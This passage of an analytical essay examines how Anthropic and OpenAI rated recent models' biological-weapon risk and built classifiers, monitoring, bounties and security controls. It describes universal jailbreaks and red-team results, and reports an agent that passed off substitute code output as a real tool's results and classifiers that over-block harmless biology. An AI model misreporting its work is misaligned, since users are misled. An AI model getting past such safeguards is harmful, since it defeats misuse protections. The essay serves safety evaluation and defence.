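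Anthropic nevertheless wrote that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds of concern", which seems too strong for a score of 0.635 on a test where 0.8 would have ruled the model in. The trial and the red teaming support a more modest claim, that Sonnet 4 was closer to 3.7 Sonnet than to Opus 4. If Anthropic was right that 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold, it could reasonably say the same of Sonnet 4.

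Anthropic no longer made this distinction between the two product lines when it released Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 2026. It gave the model the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5 and treated it as having CB-1 capabilities, the level at which a model can help with known types of weapon.

### How Anthropic ruled out ASL-4

To release Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic had to determine that the model did not need ASL-4 protections. The ASL-4 threshold concerned help to state weapons programmes. Anthropic described its work on such threats as preliminary but was confident that Opus 4 was far from the threshold.

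An expert in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days questioning helpful-only versions of Claude Opus 4 about weapon design and found that it gave some uplift in at least one place but was about as capable as a helpful-only version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was unlikely to help specialists to a substantially concerning degree.

SecureBio also wrote a set of "creative biology" questions about engineering harmless organisms, as a weak stand-in for work on novel weapons. Opus 4 averaged 0.45, against 0.41 for 3.7 Sonnet and 0.37 for Sonnet 4. SecureBio expected human experts to score about 0.10 but had not yet tested any. The questions had no clear pass mark, so Anthropic treated the similar scores of Opus 4 and its predecessor as weak evidence that the new model was not much more dangerous.

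When Anthropic took the best of 30 answers to each creative biology question, Opus 4's score rose to 0.81. The company preferred the average score because an attacker could not tell which answers were correct. It had not applied that reasoning to the virology tasks, where it counted the best of five attempts. Counting the best virology attempt made ASL-3 harder to rule out, while averaging the creative biology answers made ASL-4 easier to rule out.

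The last tests were six computational tasks on analysing and engineering pathogens, which Anthropic had developed with Faculty.ai. On four, all the models scored clearly below the level of concern. On another, half the outputs from Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were above the lower of two thresholds, and on the remaining one a substantial number were. Anthropic discounted some of the high scores because the models could find answers in the scientific literature or recall them from training, which is different from analysing a new pathogen.

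This is thin evidence for a confident conclusion, since it includes two days with one expert and a set of questions that Anthropic itself considered weak. The company demanded stronger evidence when it asked whether Opus 4 could stay at ASL-2. The difference is partly justified, because the ASL-4 threshold is much higher and Opus 4 could not consistently complete the tasks even with specialist tools. But two of the three tests relied on a comparison with 3.7 Sonnet, which is useful only if Anthropic was right to judge earlier that 3.7 Sonnet was far from the threshold. Anthropic recognized this problem in the creative biology questions, warning that a model could cross an important threshold through a series of small improvements without anyone noticing.

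## OpenAI's decision to treat ChatGPT agent as High capability

Eight weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites, run code and carry out long tasks. OpenAI released it on 17 July 2025 as a High capability model in biology and chemistry. Less than a year earlier, the company had rated its leading model's biological risk as Low. Its system cards from the months in between show how its judgment changed, and that test scores accounted for little of the later change.

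### From Low to Medium in 2024

In the *GPT-4o System Card*, published on 8 August 2024, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o did not "advance biological threat creation capabilities" enough to reach Medium. Part of the evidence was a new trial in which OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to use the internet, GPT-4o, or a research-only version of GPT-4o that did not refuse questions. Only the experts had used such a version in the GPT-4 trial. OpenAI's description implies that novices used it too this time, which would make the design better. But OpenAI published the pass rates only as a chart and did not state in the text whether GPT-4o helped.

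In a post also titled *GPT-4o System Card*, the commentator Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that the chart showed GPT-4o clearly helping users, although OpenAI did not say so. He found it puzzling that novices scored about as well as experts. If he read the chart correctly, the Low rating is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's scale, which rated a model Medium if it gave experts meaningful help in creating a known threat. The help may have been too small to count as meaningful, but OpenAI had never said how much help would.

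OpenAI published its first system card for the o1 models on 12 September 2024. These models work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI rated the preview version Medium and gave the full model the same rating in December. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) states that o1 could "help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat".

The evidence that o1 helped experts was fairly strong. Six biologists used it for a week to answer long questions about biological threats, and all six found that it added significantly to what they could find on the internet. Another 46 compared answers from a version of o1 without safety training with some of the best answers that experts had written using the internet. They judged the model's answer more accurate 75 per cent of the time and easier to carry out in a laboratory 80 per cent of the time.

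OpenAI dismissed the danger from novices in one sentence, writing that the models "do not enable non-experts to create biological threats" because this takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". That reason does not depend on any test result. It would apply to any model that only exchanges text and images with its user, however much the model knew, so read literally, it means no such model could reach High.

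### "On the cusp" in early 2025

OpenAI dropped this argument within three months. Its *Deep Research System Card*, from February 2025, covered a tool built on an early version of o3 that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI kept the Medium rating but wrote that several of its biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known threats. It expected models to cross the High threshold soon and was investing more in safeguards.

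The models' scores had changed much less than OpenAI's wording. On SecureBio's multiple-choice questions about virology experiments, o1 had scored 59 per cent and deep research 62 per cent at best. On the biology questions in WMDP, the score rose from 86 to 90 per cent. GPT-4o had scored about 41 per cent on the virology questions (author's arithmetic, from the differences OpenAI reported), so the big jump had come earlier, between GPT-4o and o1. Yet after that jump, OpenAI still wrote that its models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats.

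Specialists from the company Signature Science who tested deep research told OpenAI that o1 was good at collecting biological knowledge, while deep research could connect scattered sources and apply them in new ways. But they considered none of deep research's answers both novel and technically feasible. Other experts, after limited use of the model, thought that the average novice "would not be fully enabled" by it to create a biological threat.

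Between December and February, OpenAI had also gone from asking whether a model could replace laboratory skills to asking whether it could meaningfully help someone without much experience. The February question is closer to the threshold OpenAI had set in 2023. A model can give a beginner a lot of help even if it falls well short of replacing a laboratory scientist.

In April, OpenAI repeated the phrase "on the cusp" in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, the first models it released under the revised Preparedness Framework. Its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews test results and recommends safeguards, determined that neither model reached High in any category.

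The revised framework defined High more precisely, as giving novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Helping experts no longer counted as High. Helping an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat counted as Critical, the level above. A model that helped experts with a less dangerous novel threat would have been High under the beta framework but now met neither definition.

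On 18 June 2025, OpenAI announced that it expected "upcoming AI models will reach 'High' levels of capability in biology". It placed o3 below that threshold but said the model already had an early version of the protections OpenAI was preparing. The company considered it unacceptable "to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how strong safeguards should be.

ChatGPT agent came out 29 days after the forecast. OpenAI had probably seen some of the agent's results when it published the forecast, so the July decision does little to confirm it. The forecast is better evidence of OpenAI's intentions. Like Anthropic, OpenAI had begun building the protections before any test result clearly required them.

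### OpenAI's own tests of the agent

ChatGPT agent largely combined existing products. OpenAI joined deep research to Operator, a tool that controls a web browser, and added a terminal for running code and access to users' files. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the model as part of the same family as o3. OpenAI announced the High classification while conceding that "we do not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" to cause severe biological harm.

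That sentence describes a looser threshold than the framework's. The framework requires the model's assistance to enable novices to create a threat, and a model could help a novice a lot without enabling them to create one. OpenAI was therefore unsure whether the agent met even the looser threshold.

The table gives the results of three written tests for which OpenAI had human expert scores. A consensus score is the score a group of experts gets by pooling its answers, and the 80th-percentile expert scored higher than about four in five of the others.

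| Test | Experts' scores | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images (350 multiple-choice questions) | average 40 per cent | above the average, but no higher than earlier models |
| Finding errors in published protocols (108 open questions) | median 42 per cent, consensus 54 per cent | highest of the models, but below both |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (multiple choice) | 80th percentile 63 per cent, consensus 80 per cent | above the 80th percentile but below the consensus |

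The virology result was no reason to move the agent to High. Every model OpenAI tested beat the experts' average, including GPT-4o, which it had rated Low. (SecureBio later replaced these questions with the harder version on which experts averaged 22.1 per cent.)

The tacit-knowledge questions also did not distinguish the agent from its predecessors, because all the models compared beat the 80th-percentile expert. In August 2024, OpenAI had reported that GPT-4o scored 69 per cent on what appears to be the same set, though it combined ten answers to each question to get that figure. Three weeks after the agent's release, OpenAI wrote that o3 still had the highest score.

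ChatGPT agent led only on the protocol questions, and only because OpenAI had lowered o3's score. In April, OpenAI reported that a helpful-only version of o3 with web browsing scored 43 per cent, one point above the median expert. A model that can browse may find a published answer instead of working it out, which OpenAI calls contamination. By July, OpenAI had done more to remove such cases and reported a lower score for o3. The agent scored below 42 per cent, which is less than o3's original score. OpenAI was right to make the correction, but a test this sensitive to contamination is weak evidence of a small improvement.

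OpenAI's other tests added little information. On long written questions about the five stages of making a biological threat, the agent scored above 20 per cent at every stage, as did o3 with browsing. OpenAI had already said in February that models were reaching the limit of what this test could measure.

Signature Science again tested whether the model could help with novel weapons and found no significant uplift beyond existing resources. OpenAI had reported that these experts rated no scenario High or Critical for o1 and deep research, but for the agent it reported only that they rated none Critical. It may have left out High because the new framework covers novel threats only at the Critical level, but readers cannot tell whether any scenario would have been High on the old scale.

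### What SecureBio found

The strongest evidence for the classification came from eight members of SecureBio, an outside organisation, who tested a helpful-only version of the agent. They found it roughly equal to o3 on most tasks but better on those that required finding and analysing several sources, which they thought gave it "some qualitatively new capabilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor". Anthropic's partners had said something similar about Opus 4, but OpenAI published some of the reasons for SecureBio's judgment.

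SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent by hand on small sets of questions, most of which it divided into hard questions that o3 usually failed and control questions that o3 always answered correctly. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the agent matched o3, answering all ten control questions correctly and failing all 15 hard ones. It did worse than o3 on two other tests, which covered dangerous human pathogens and general molecular biology. But those two results are weak evidence of what the agent could do, because it seemed to change during SecureBio's testing. It began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of working through a long series of searches.

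The agent did better on World-Class Biology, SecureBio's test of rare expertise. SecureBio picked ten questions that mainly require a thorough literature search, including some that can be answered only from a single publication. The agent got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

That gain is probably real. If the agent had been no better than o3 and had a 15 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, it would have got four or more right only about 5 per cent of the time (author's arithmetic). But SecureBio chose questions that suited the agent's search abilities and that o3 typically got wrong, and almost any new model will look better on questions that its predecessor fails. The result is good evidence that the agent was better at finding obscure publications, but it doesn't measure how much the agent had improved in biology as a whole.

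SecureBio also gave the agent practical tasks on a computer. It designed DNA fragments for a common laboratory technique almost perfectly, though OpenAI later reported a perfect score for o3 on the same task. It partly succeeded at a task that, if completed, would help an attacker obtain a pathogen, and it avoided a mistake that had often made earlier models fail. When asked to use a protein-design tool, the agent could not install it, so it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's results, which a novice might well believe. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same thing.

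Two virologists from SecureBio, who had six and ten years of laboratory experience with dangerous human viruses, spent about ten hours questioning the agent. They found that it cited sources more accurately than earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to reach. It could also answer a request with several parts, such as background, experimental design, protocols and practical advice, in one exchange. They thought this gave a user "a clearer pathway to potential harm".

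This relates to a weakness of the written tests. A novice may not know how to divide a project into the right questions, and being able to give a model the whole project at once removes some of that difficulty. But the virologists inferred this from their own use of the agent, and no novices took part.

### The seven invited experts

OpenAI also asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version of the agent. In a survey, they rated how well it completed tasks and how much it might help people of different skill levels. On average, they rated its knowledge and troubleshooting at the level of a subject expert. It did less well when it had to act for the user, for example by operating a biological design tool, partly because of incomplete responses and technical faults.

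The experts thought the agent could provide substantial uplift and might reduce days of research to minutes. But they expected it to help mainly graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already have laboratory experience and judgment. Someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of biology would still need practical skills and the ability to critically assess the agent's answers.

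The experts also found errors that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. If an attempt requires several long experiments, one such error in each could delay it by more than a year. The experts still thought a resourceful, persistent novice posed a real threat, since recovering from mistakes takes persistence.

These experts described a model that helped people above the novice level considerably, but it was uncertain how much it helped novices. That would have fitted Medium quite well under the beta framework. The High threshold concerns novices, and the experts' findings about them support "not yet ruled out" better than "crossed". Seven people's impressions after a few hours are also limited evidence for either conclusion.

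### A trial with novices

OpenAI did run a trial with novices, but it tested the agent's safeguards and used an early version of the product planned for release. An initial round with experienced red teamers checked the method. A contractor then recruited people with backgrounds in science and technology subjects other than biology.

Participants had at least a day to get used to the agent, then took two one-hour quizzes, one on anthrax and one on abrin, a plant toxin. Each quiz required 10 to 15 long written answers. Participants used ChatGPT agent for one quiz, and search engines and other resources but no language model for the other. For each quiz, the people who used the agent were different from the people who did not.

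| Quiz | Average without the agent | Average with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3% (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9% (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4% (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7% (33 people) |

The ± figures are 95 per cent confidence intervals, so the agent's effect could have been anywhere from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15 on the abrin scores, and from a loss of about 13 to a gain of about 11 on the anthrax scores (author's arithmetic).

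OpenAI tested whether the agent's effect was greater than 0.6 standard deviations, not whether the agent had any effect at all. It chose this benchmark in advance and called it a large effect. The results were not significant, with p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax.

The trial's p-values are so close to 1 that they are fairly good evidence against a large effect, especially for anthrax, whereas a non-significant result in most trials leaves the question open. A p-value of 0.95 for the claim that an effect is greater than 0.6 is equivalent to a p-value of 0.05 for the claim that it is smaller. The trial does not exclude a moderate effect, and the best estimate for abrin is a gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation (author's arithmetic).

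OpenAI first described the result carefully, saying that the agent did not have a large effect in this setting. Later in the same card, OpenAI cited the trial as showing that "novices were unable to gain significant uplift". Readers could easily take that to mean the agent gave novices no real help, which the trial did not establish.

The trial also cannot show whether the agent belonged above or below the High threshold. Participants faced refusals and filters, so a low score might mean either that the model knew too little or that its safeguards worked. To measure the model's own ability, OpenAI would have needed to give novices the helpful-only version that it gave to SecureBio and the seven experts. It may have been unwilling to do so, since it had earlier been reluctant to let students use such a version of GPT-4.

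### The argument from small gains

None of these results showed that the agent had crossed the threshold, so OpenAI based its decision on the progress across successive models. It wrote that earlier models were "already on the cusp of High capability classification" and that the agent was an incremental improvement on them. OpenAI believed that although "each recent increase in capability may appear minor", such increases together "can move the model across" the threshold.

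OpenAI's argument for treating ChatGPT agent as High capability depends on earlier models having been close to the threshold, the agent being better than they were, and its improvements together giving a novice more help. OpenAI claimed only that such improvements can take a model past the threshold, not that these had. The argument therefore also depends on OpenAI's rule of taking precautions under uncertainty.

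Adding up small gains makes sense when tests are too weak to detect each one. Suppose, with invented figures, that novices score 30 points on a planning test with one model and 3 points more with each new release, and that a score of 50 would be dangerous. If a trial can detect only differences of at least 8 points, a developer who compares each model with its predecessor will never find an increase, even though the score reaches 51 with the seventh new release. Comparing each model with the first one would reveal the increase by the third new release.

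OpenAI's definition of High allows for this, because its baseline, like Anthropic's, stays fixed while models improve. But OpenAI published no measurement against that baseline. SecureBio compared the agent with o3, the written tests compared it with experts, and the novices in the control group used the internet as it was in 2025.

The claim that earlier models were close to the threshold is also hard to check. OpenAI had made this claim since February based on written tests, and GPT-4o had already exceeded the human level on at least one of them while rated Low. OpenAI has never published a threshold score for High, so "on the cusp" is a judgment by its staff and advisers about how much written answers would help a novice in practice.

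The evidence that ChatGPT agent improved on o3 is clear for literature searches and long requests, but weak or absent for troubleshooting experiments. How much the agent helps novices therefore depends on why they fail. If they cannot find the right paper, it brought them nearer to success, but if they cannot tell why an experiment went wrong, it was hardly better than o3.

A critic could also object that the argument doesn't specify when a model crosses the High threshold. It therefore can't explain why OpenAI made the decision in July. OpenAI could have used the same reasoning at several earlier dates, including April, when o3 improved on models that OpenAI had already described as on the cusp. In July, OpenAI did not explain why the step to ChatGPT agent called for a High classification when the step to o3 had not.

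OpenAI can reasonably reply that nobody can identify the point at which a model crosses the threshold, and that a developer who waits for a clear one may miss it. Because the tests are so imprecise, OpenAI would probably learn which model had crossed only some time after releasing it. Waiting for an attack would be the most certain way to find out, but OpenAI's June statement rejected that approach. OpenAI had also argued after its GPT-4 trial that a missed danger could do much more harm than a false alarm.

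This reply persuasively defends the precaution. It does not show that the agent has High capability, and OpenAI did not claim that it does. But it makes the boundary depend on when a company decides it has been close for long enough, which outsiders cannot verify. A less cautious developer with the same results could have kept writing "on the cusp" for several more releases.

### GPT-5

OpenAI's next major release shows how little the classification had come to depend on test results. On 7 August 2025, three weeks after the agent's release, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) announced that OpenAI would also treat gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model within GPT-5, as High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI repeated that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe harm.

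In July, OpenAI argued that a series of small steps could take a model over the High threshold. In August, it gave a different reason for classifying a newer model as High. It wrote that the model "remains on the cusp of being able to reach this capability", and that it was applying the classification "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for future updates that might be more capable.

SecureBio found GPT-5 broadly similar to o3, which OpenAI had rated below High capability less than four months earlier. The table shows the average scores of the standard versions of both models on SecureBio's knowledge tests.

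| Test | GPT-5 (thinking) | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4 per cent | 42.0 per cent | 22.6 per cent |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7 per cent | 58.3 per cent | 30.8 per cent |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0 per cent | 49.2 per cent | 32.4 per cent |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6 per cent | 44.1 per cent | not given |

SecureBio got similar results when it compared helpful-only versions of GPT-5 and o3 on longer tasks. GPT-5 scored 0.825 on a virology design task and o3 scored 0.830. On a task that involved programming a laboratory robot, GPT-5 scored 0.15, below both o3 and the human average of 0.22.

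OpenAI had also built a new test to avoid the problem of published answers. PhD scientists wrote 52 procedures from their own laboratory work, none of them available online, and added realistic mistakes for a model to find. Twelve other experts attempted the questions, and their 80th-percentile score was 36.4 per cent. GPT-5 scored higher than any other model, but only one percentage point higher than o3.

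OpenAI therefore classified two models of nearly equal ability differently. Either o3 was capable enough to warrant High protections in April, or GPT-5 was probably still below the threshold in August. The capabilities SecureBio measured cannot explain the change of label. The models' actual protections differed less than their labels, however, because o3 already had early versions of some of them.

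OpenAI had practical reasons for treating GPT-5 as High. It had just built the full set of safeguards for ChatGPT agent, and extending them to GPT-5 presumably took less work than building them had. OpenAI also expected to update the model, and treating the whole product as High from the start avoided having to decide after each update whether a small gain meant it had finally reached the High threshold. However, the need to prepare for future updates would apply to almost any leading model. A developer that accepts this reason no longer needs a test result to classify a new model as High, and would need strong evidence to classify one as anything lower.

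## The safeguards that the new classifications brought

Most people who used Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent would not have noticed the higher classification. It mainly affected answers about biology, which might stop partway or stay deliberately general. People who kept asking ChatGPT agent for help with weapons could lose their accounts. The companies added software to check conversations, had staff investigate what it flagged, and tightened control over who could access the models' weights.

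### Why the safeguards target long projects

Neither company tried to block every fact that might interest an attacker. Anthropic assumed in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that a non-expert would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. OpenAI also expected an attacker to need weeks or months of persistent questioning. Anthropic did not design its measures to withhold single facts that anyone can look up, because such a fact gives no uplift over the internet.

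To get help throughout a long project, an attacker would need a universal jailbreak, a prompting strategy that reliably gets past the safeguards on almost any question in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) argued that novices need this reliability because they usually cannot check scientific claims and need detailed answers at every step where they would otherwise get stuck.

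Anthropic admitted that this assumption might be wrong, because someone might get a good plan from the model quickly and then carry it out over months without further help. The company thought this less likely and provisionally left it out of its main analysis. But its planning trial for Opus 4 had found a large gain after at most two days with the model, whereas the safeguards mainly targeted much longer use.

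Anthropic's policy required protections "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic took this to mean that it had to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. It set no numerical target because nobody could measure the underlying risk, and it acknowledged that others might read the policy more strictly.

### How Anthropic's classifiers work

Anthropic's main defence for Opus 4 is Constitutional Classifiers, a set of separate language models that check what users write and what Opus 4 answers. They are named after Anthropic's "constitution", a written list of permitted and prohibited content. For Opus 4, Anthropic sorted uses into three groups: prohibited, clearly permissible, and possibly legitimate but also relevant to an attack.

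Sharma and colleagues used a helpful-only model to write large numbers of questions and answers covering each category on the list. They translated and reworded these examples, and disguised some in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent new attacks, and added harmless questions so that the classifiers would not block too much. They then trained the classifiers, which are themselves language models, to tell harmful examples from harmless ones. When a new threat appears, staff can edit the list and generate fresh examples.

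One classifier checks the user's input. Another checks the answer as the model writes it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After *k* tokens, it estimates

*p*(the full answer is harmful | *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ)

where *t*₁ to *t*ₖ are the tokens so far. If the estimate passes a set level, the system cuts the answer off, so a user may see the beginning of an answer that the classifier then blocks. Setting the level lower catches more harmful answers but also interrupts more harmless ones.

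At first, the classifiers on Opus 4 covered only biological weapons, although the CBRN-3 threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it was considering extending the classifiers to some of these.

### How the classifiers performed in tests

Anthropic first invited 405 outsiders to attack a prototype. It set ten prohibited questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, 183 people actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power to run.

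Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, 86 per cent succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4 per cent against Claude with the classifiers. The classifiers increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. They raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

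In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got answers to all eight in the first five days. In the last two days, four people did, out of 339 who got an answer to at least one. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and they averaged 50. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close.

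A real attacker would face some difficulties that the participants did not. Participants learned from an automated grader whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas an attacker might have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal operation it could fix weaknesses as people found them.

Getting past a classifier may also make the answers worse. Across the eight questions, successful jailbreaks averaged 4.8 points for detail, compared with 7.0 for a model without safeguards (author's arithmetic). Anthropic acknowledged that the gap existed partly because participants moved on as soon as they reached a passing score. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored higher than those from the model without safeguards.

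A small trial gives better evidence on this point. Anthropic divided 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience into three equal groups and asked them to plan how to acquire a virus. One group had only internet search, another had a model without safeguards, and the third had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The group whose model had no safeguards did significantly better than each of the other two, and Anthropic found no significant difference between those two.

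With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. The more informative result is that the jailbreak group did clearly worse than the unguarded group, even though Anthropic had given the jailbreak group an extra day because of technical problems. But the trial tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against assuming that others would weaken a model as much.

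None of these attacks targeted the classifiers that Anthropic released with Opus 4. Those were smaller and tuned to interrupt fewer harmless conversations, so Anthropic warned that they might be less robust. In automated tests shortly before release, they blocked 99.7 per cent of 10,000 disguised versions of harmful biology questions, and everything from an internal trial about planning an attack. They also stopped 98.3 per cent of the successful attacks that Anthropic had saved from earlier testing, compared with 93.1 per cent for the prototype. These are good results against known methods, but they cannot show how well the classifiers would block a new one. Before the release, testers had also found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic said it had fixes for.

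### Finding and repairing jailbreaks

Because some jailbreaks will get through, Anthropic also set up ways to find them quickly. It offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks and hired outside firms to watch public forums and black markets. Its offline monitoring used slower but more powerful classifiers to check conversations afterwards for signs of successful jailbreaks.

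To repair a weakness, Anthropic has a language model write many variations of the reported jailbreak and retrains the classifier on them. It tested this method on about 16,000 prompts from previous red teaming. Training on variations of the earlier half reduced the share of attacks that succeeded in the later half from 11 to 0.53 per cent. Building the new classifier took less than an hour, although testing and installing it could take days. Anthropic expected to fix most problems within ten days but said a fundamental weakness might take months.

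Anthropic estimated that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Over a three-month project, that could mean 9 to 18 days of access (author's arithmetic), and a person can ask dozens of questions in one day. The estimate is reassuring only if attackers need continuous help, or if the available jailbreaks make the model's answers much worse. Anthropic believed both, but had stronger evidence that jailbreaks make the answers worse.

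### Protecting the weights

All of these protections fail if someone steals the weights and runs the model elsewhere. For ASL-3, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access is temporary. Company computers run only approved software. About 5.2 per cent of Anthropic's staff worked on security or related tasks, within the 5 to 10 per cent that its standard anticipated.

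Anthropic considered its limits on outgoing data the most unusual of these controls. Because a model's weights are so large, limiting the transfer rate can greatly slow their theft. To use invented figures, copying one terabyte of weights would take about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second but about nine days at 10 megabits per second, which would give the security team much longer to notice. These limits were still preliminary when Anthropic released Opus 4, but it expected eventually to make them strict enough that stealing the weights undetected would be very hard.

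After Anthropic's revision of 14 May, the ASL-3 security standard no longer required protection against insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that handle the model weights. OpenAI listed protections similar to Anthropic's for ChatGPT agent, including limits on outgoing data, but published fewer details.

### OpenAI's layers of protection

OpenAI relied more than Anthropic on changing how the model answers. It divided biological content into three categories. The first is help with weapons, which the model must always refuse. The second, "high risk dual use", covers practical help with designing, altering, growing or using a self-replicating biological agent, even for a purpose such as making a vaccine. The model may discuss these subjects but must not give detailed, usable instructions. The third is general scientific explanation, which the model may give. OpenAI hoped high-level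 answers would still help experts, who can supply the missing details themselves.

This policy covers more than the High threshold, which concerns only help for novices. Experts had warned OpenAI that the model might also help specialists make or modify known threats, so the company protected against that as well.

An automated two-stage check covers all of ChatGPT agent's traffic, including users' messages, the agent's use of outside tools, and its final answers. A fast classifier flags anything related to biology. A slower reasoning model then categorizes the flagged content and determines whether the user may see it.

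OpenAI published the accuracy of each layer. On the hardest prompts from red teamers with relevant doctorates, the model responded safely 87.9 per cent of the time through its training alone, compared with 77.9 per cent for o4-mini, which OpenAI had not classified as High. The fast classifier caught 96 per cent of biology-related content, and 74 per cent of what it flagged was about biology. Its false alarms matter little, because they only lead to a second check. In a deliberately difficult test, the reasoning model caught 84 per cent of the content it should have blocked, and 65 per cent of what it flagged deserved blocking.

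OpenAI used several layers because each would let some harmful content through. The two checks together would miss about 20 per cent of harmful content, and the model's training would fail on about 12 per cent of the hardest prompts. If these failures were independent, harmful content would get through all the layers about 2 per cent of the time (author's arithmetic). In practice, the rate could be higher, because a prompt that gets past the model's training may also get past the checks. OpenAI also used a different test set for each layer, so the combined figure is only a rough guide.

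The 65 per cent figure is also hard to apply to ordinary use, where dangerous requests are presumably much rarer than in the test. As an invented example, if 10 of every 10,000 biology conversations were dangerous, and the system caught 8 of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest, it would flag about 108 conversations, of which only 8 would be dangerous. OpenAI said that it had chosen to catch more dangerous content even though this would block some safe uses.

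Automated systems and biological threat specialists also review conversations for signs of misuse. OpenAI can ban users, tries to stop them from returning under other accounts, and may notify the police in extreme cases. It tested this process on two days of red-team traffic. The system sent every active red teamer for human review, and staff banned their accounts. That is a good result, though someone who attacks a system all day is probably easier to spot than a patient attacker.

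Red teamers still found weaknesses. Sixteen experienced testers with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. OpenAI either fixed the problems or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the agent. The institute could see the reasoning of OpenAI's monitors and the text of its policy, which ordinary attackers could not. OpenAI patched all seven attacks but released the agent before giving the institute the updated system to test.

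The research organisation FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three ways past some of its layers of safeguards, but none past all of them. It considered the agent more resistant than comparable models it had tested. But it warned that the safeguards depended heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and use of tools, so a failure in that monitoring could weaken the whole system.

### The cost to legitimate biology

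The burden of these measures falls mostly on biologists. OpenAI's red teamers reported 25 cases in which the agent seemed too cautious in safe conversations about biology. OpenAI thought its policy was more likely to block harmless questions than to let dangerous ones through.

Anthropic's 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals is an average across all kinds of conversation, most of which have nothing to do with biology. Its classifiers wrongly blocked 17.9 per cent of the biology questions in GPQA, a public set of difficult graduate-level science questions, and this rose to 21.5 per cent after retraining against new jailbreaks. Anthropic thought it could reduce such errors by training on more examples of harmless advanced biology. The classifiers also blocked either the question or the answer for 72.3 per cent of the items in the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic counted that as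 evidence of good coverage, but the test consists of problems that virologists meet in ordinary research.

Better classifiers can solve only part of this problem. A more accurate classifier might let through a harmless question that another would block by mistake. But when ChatGPT agent withholds detailed laboratory instructions from a vaccine researcher, it is following OpenAI's policy correctly. The same instructions might help an attacker, and OpenAI cannot easily tell whether a researcher or an attacker is asking.

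Both companies decided to vet some users and give them fewer restrictions. Anthropic exempts approved organisations from some of its classifiers after checking that they are legitimate, handle security properly and have followed its rules. It still monitors them and can turn the classifiers back on. OpenAI planned a trusted access programme for work such as biodefence, in which the model would give detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still refuse to help with weapons.

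Exemptions are a reasonable way to help established laboratories, but they do less for students or independent researchers who have no institution to vouch for them. Anthropic offered its exemptions to organisations it already had a relationship with. Exemptions also create a new risk that an attacker might steal an approved customer's access key, so Anthropic pays outside firms to look for leaked keys.

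### When the safeguards were ready

Both companies had working versions of their main safeguards before they applied the higher classification. The table compares what existed beforehand with what was in place at release.

| Safeguard | Before the higher classification | At release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers | Outsiders attacked a prototype in 2024 and an improved version in February 2025 | In use on Opus 4, for biology only |
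| Anthropic's bug bounty | Ran with the ASL-3 classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Continued on Opus 4 |
| Anthropic's limits on outgoing data | No earlier date published | In use, but preliminary |
| OpenAI's training and monitoring | Early versions in use on o3 by June 2025 | Monitoring covered all of ChatGPT agent's traffic |
| OpenAI's trusted access | Planned in June 2025 | Still in development |

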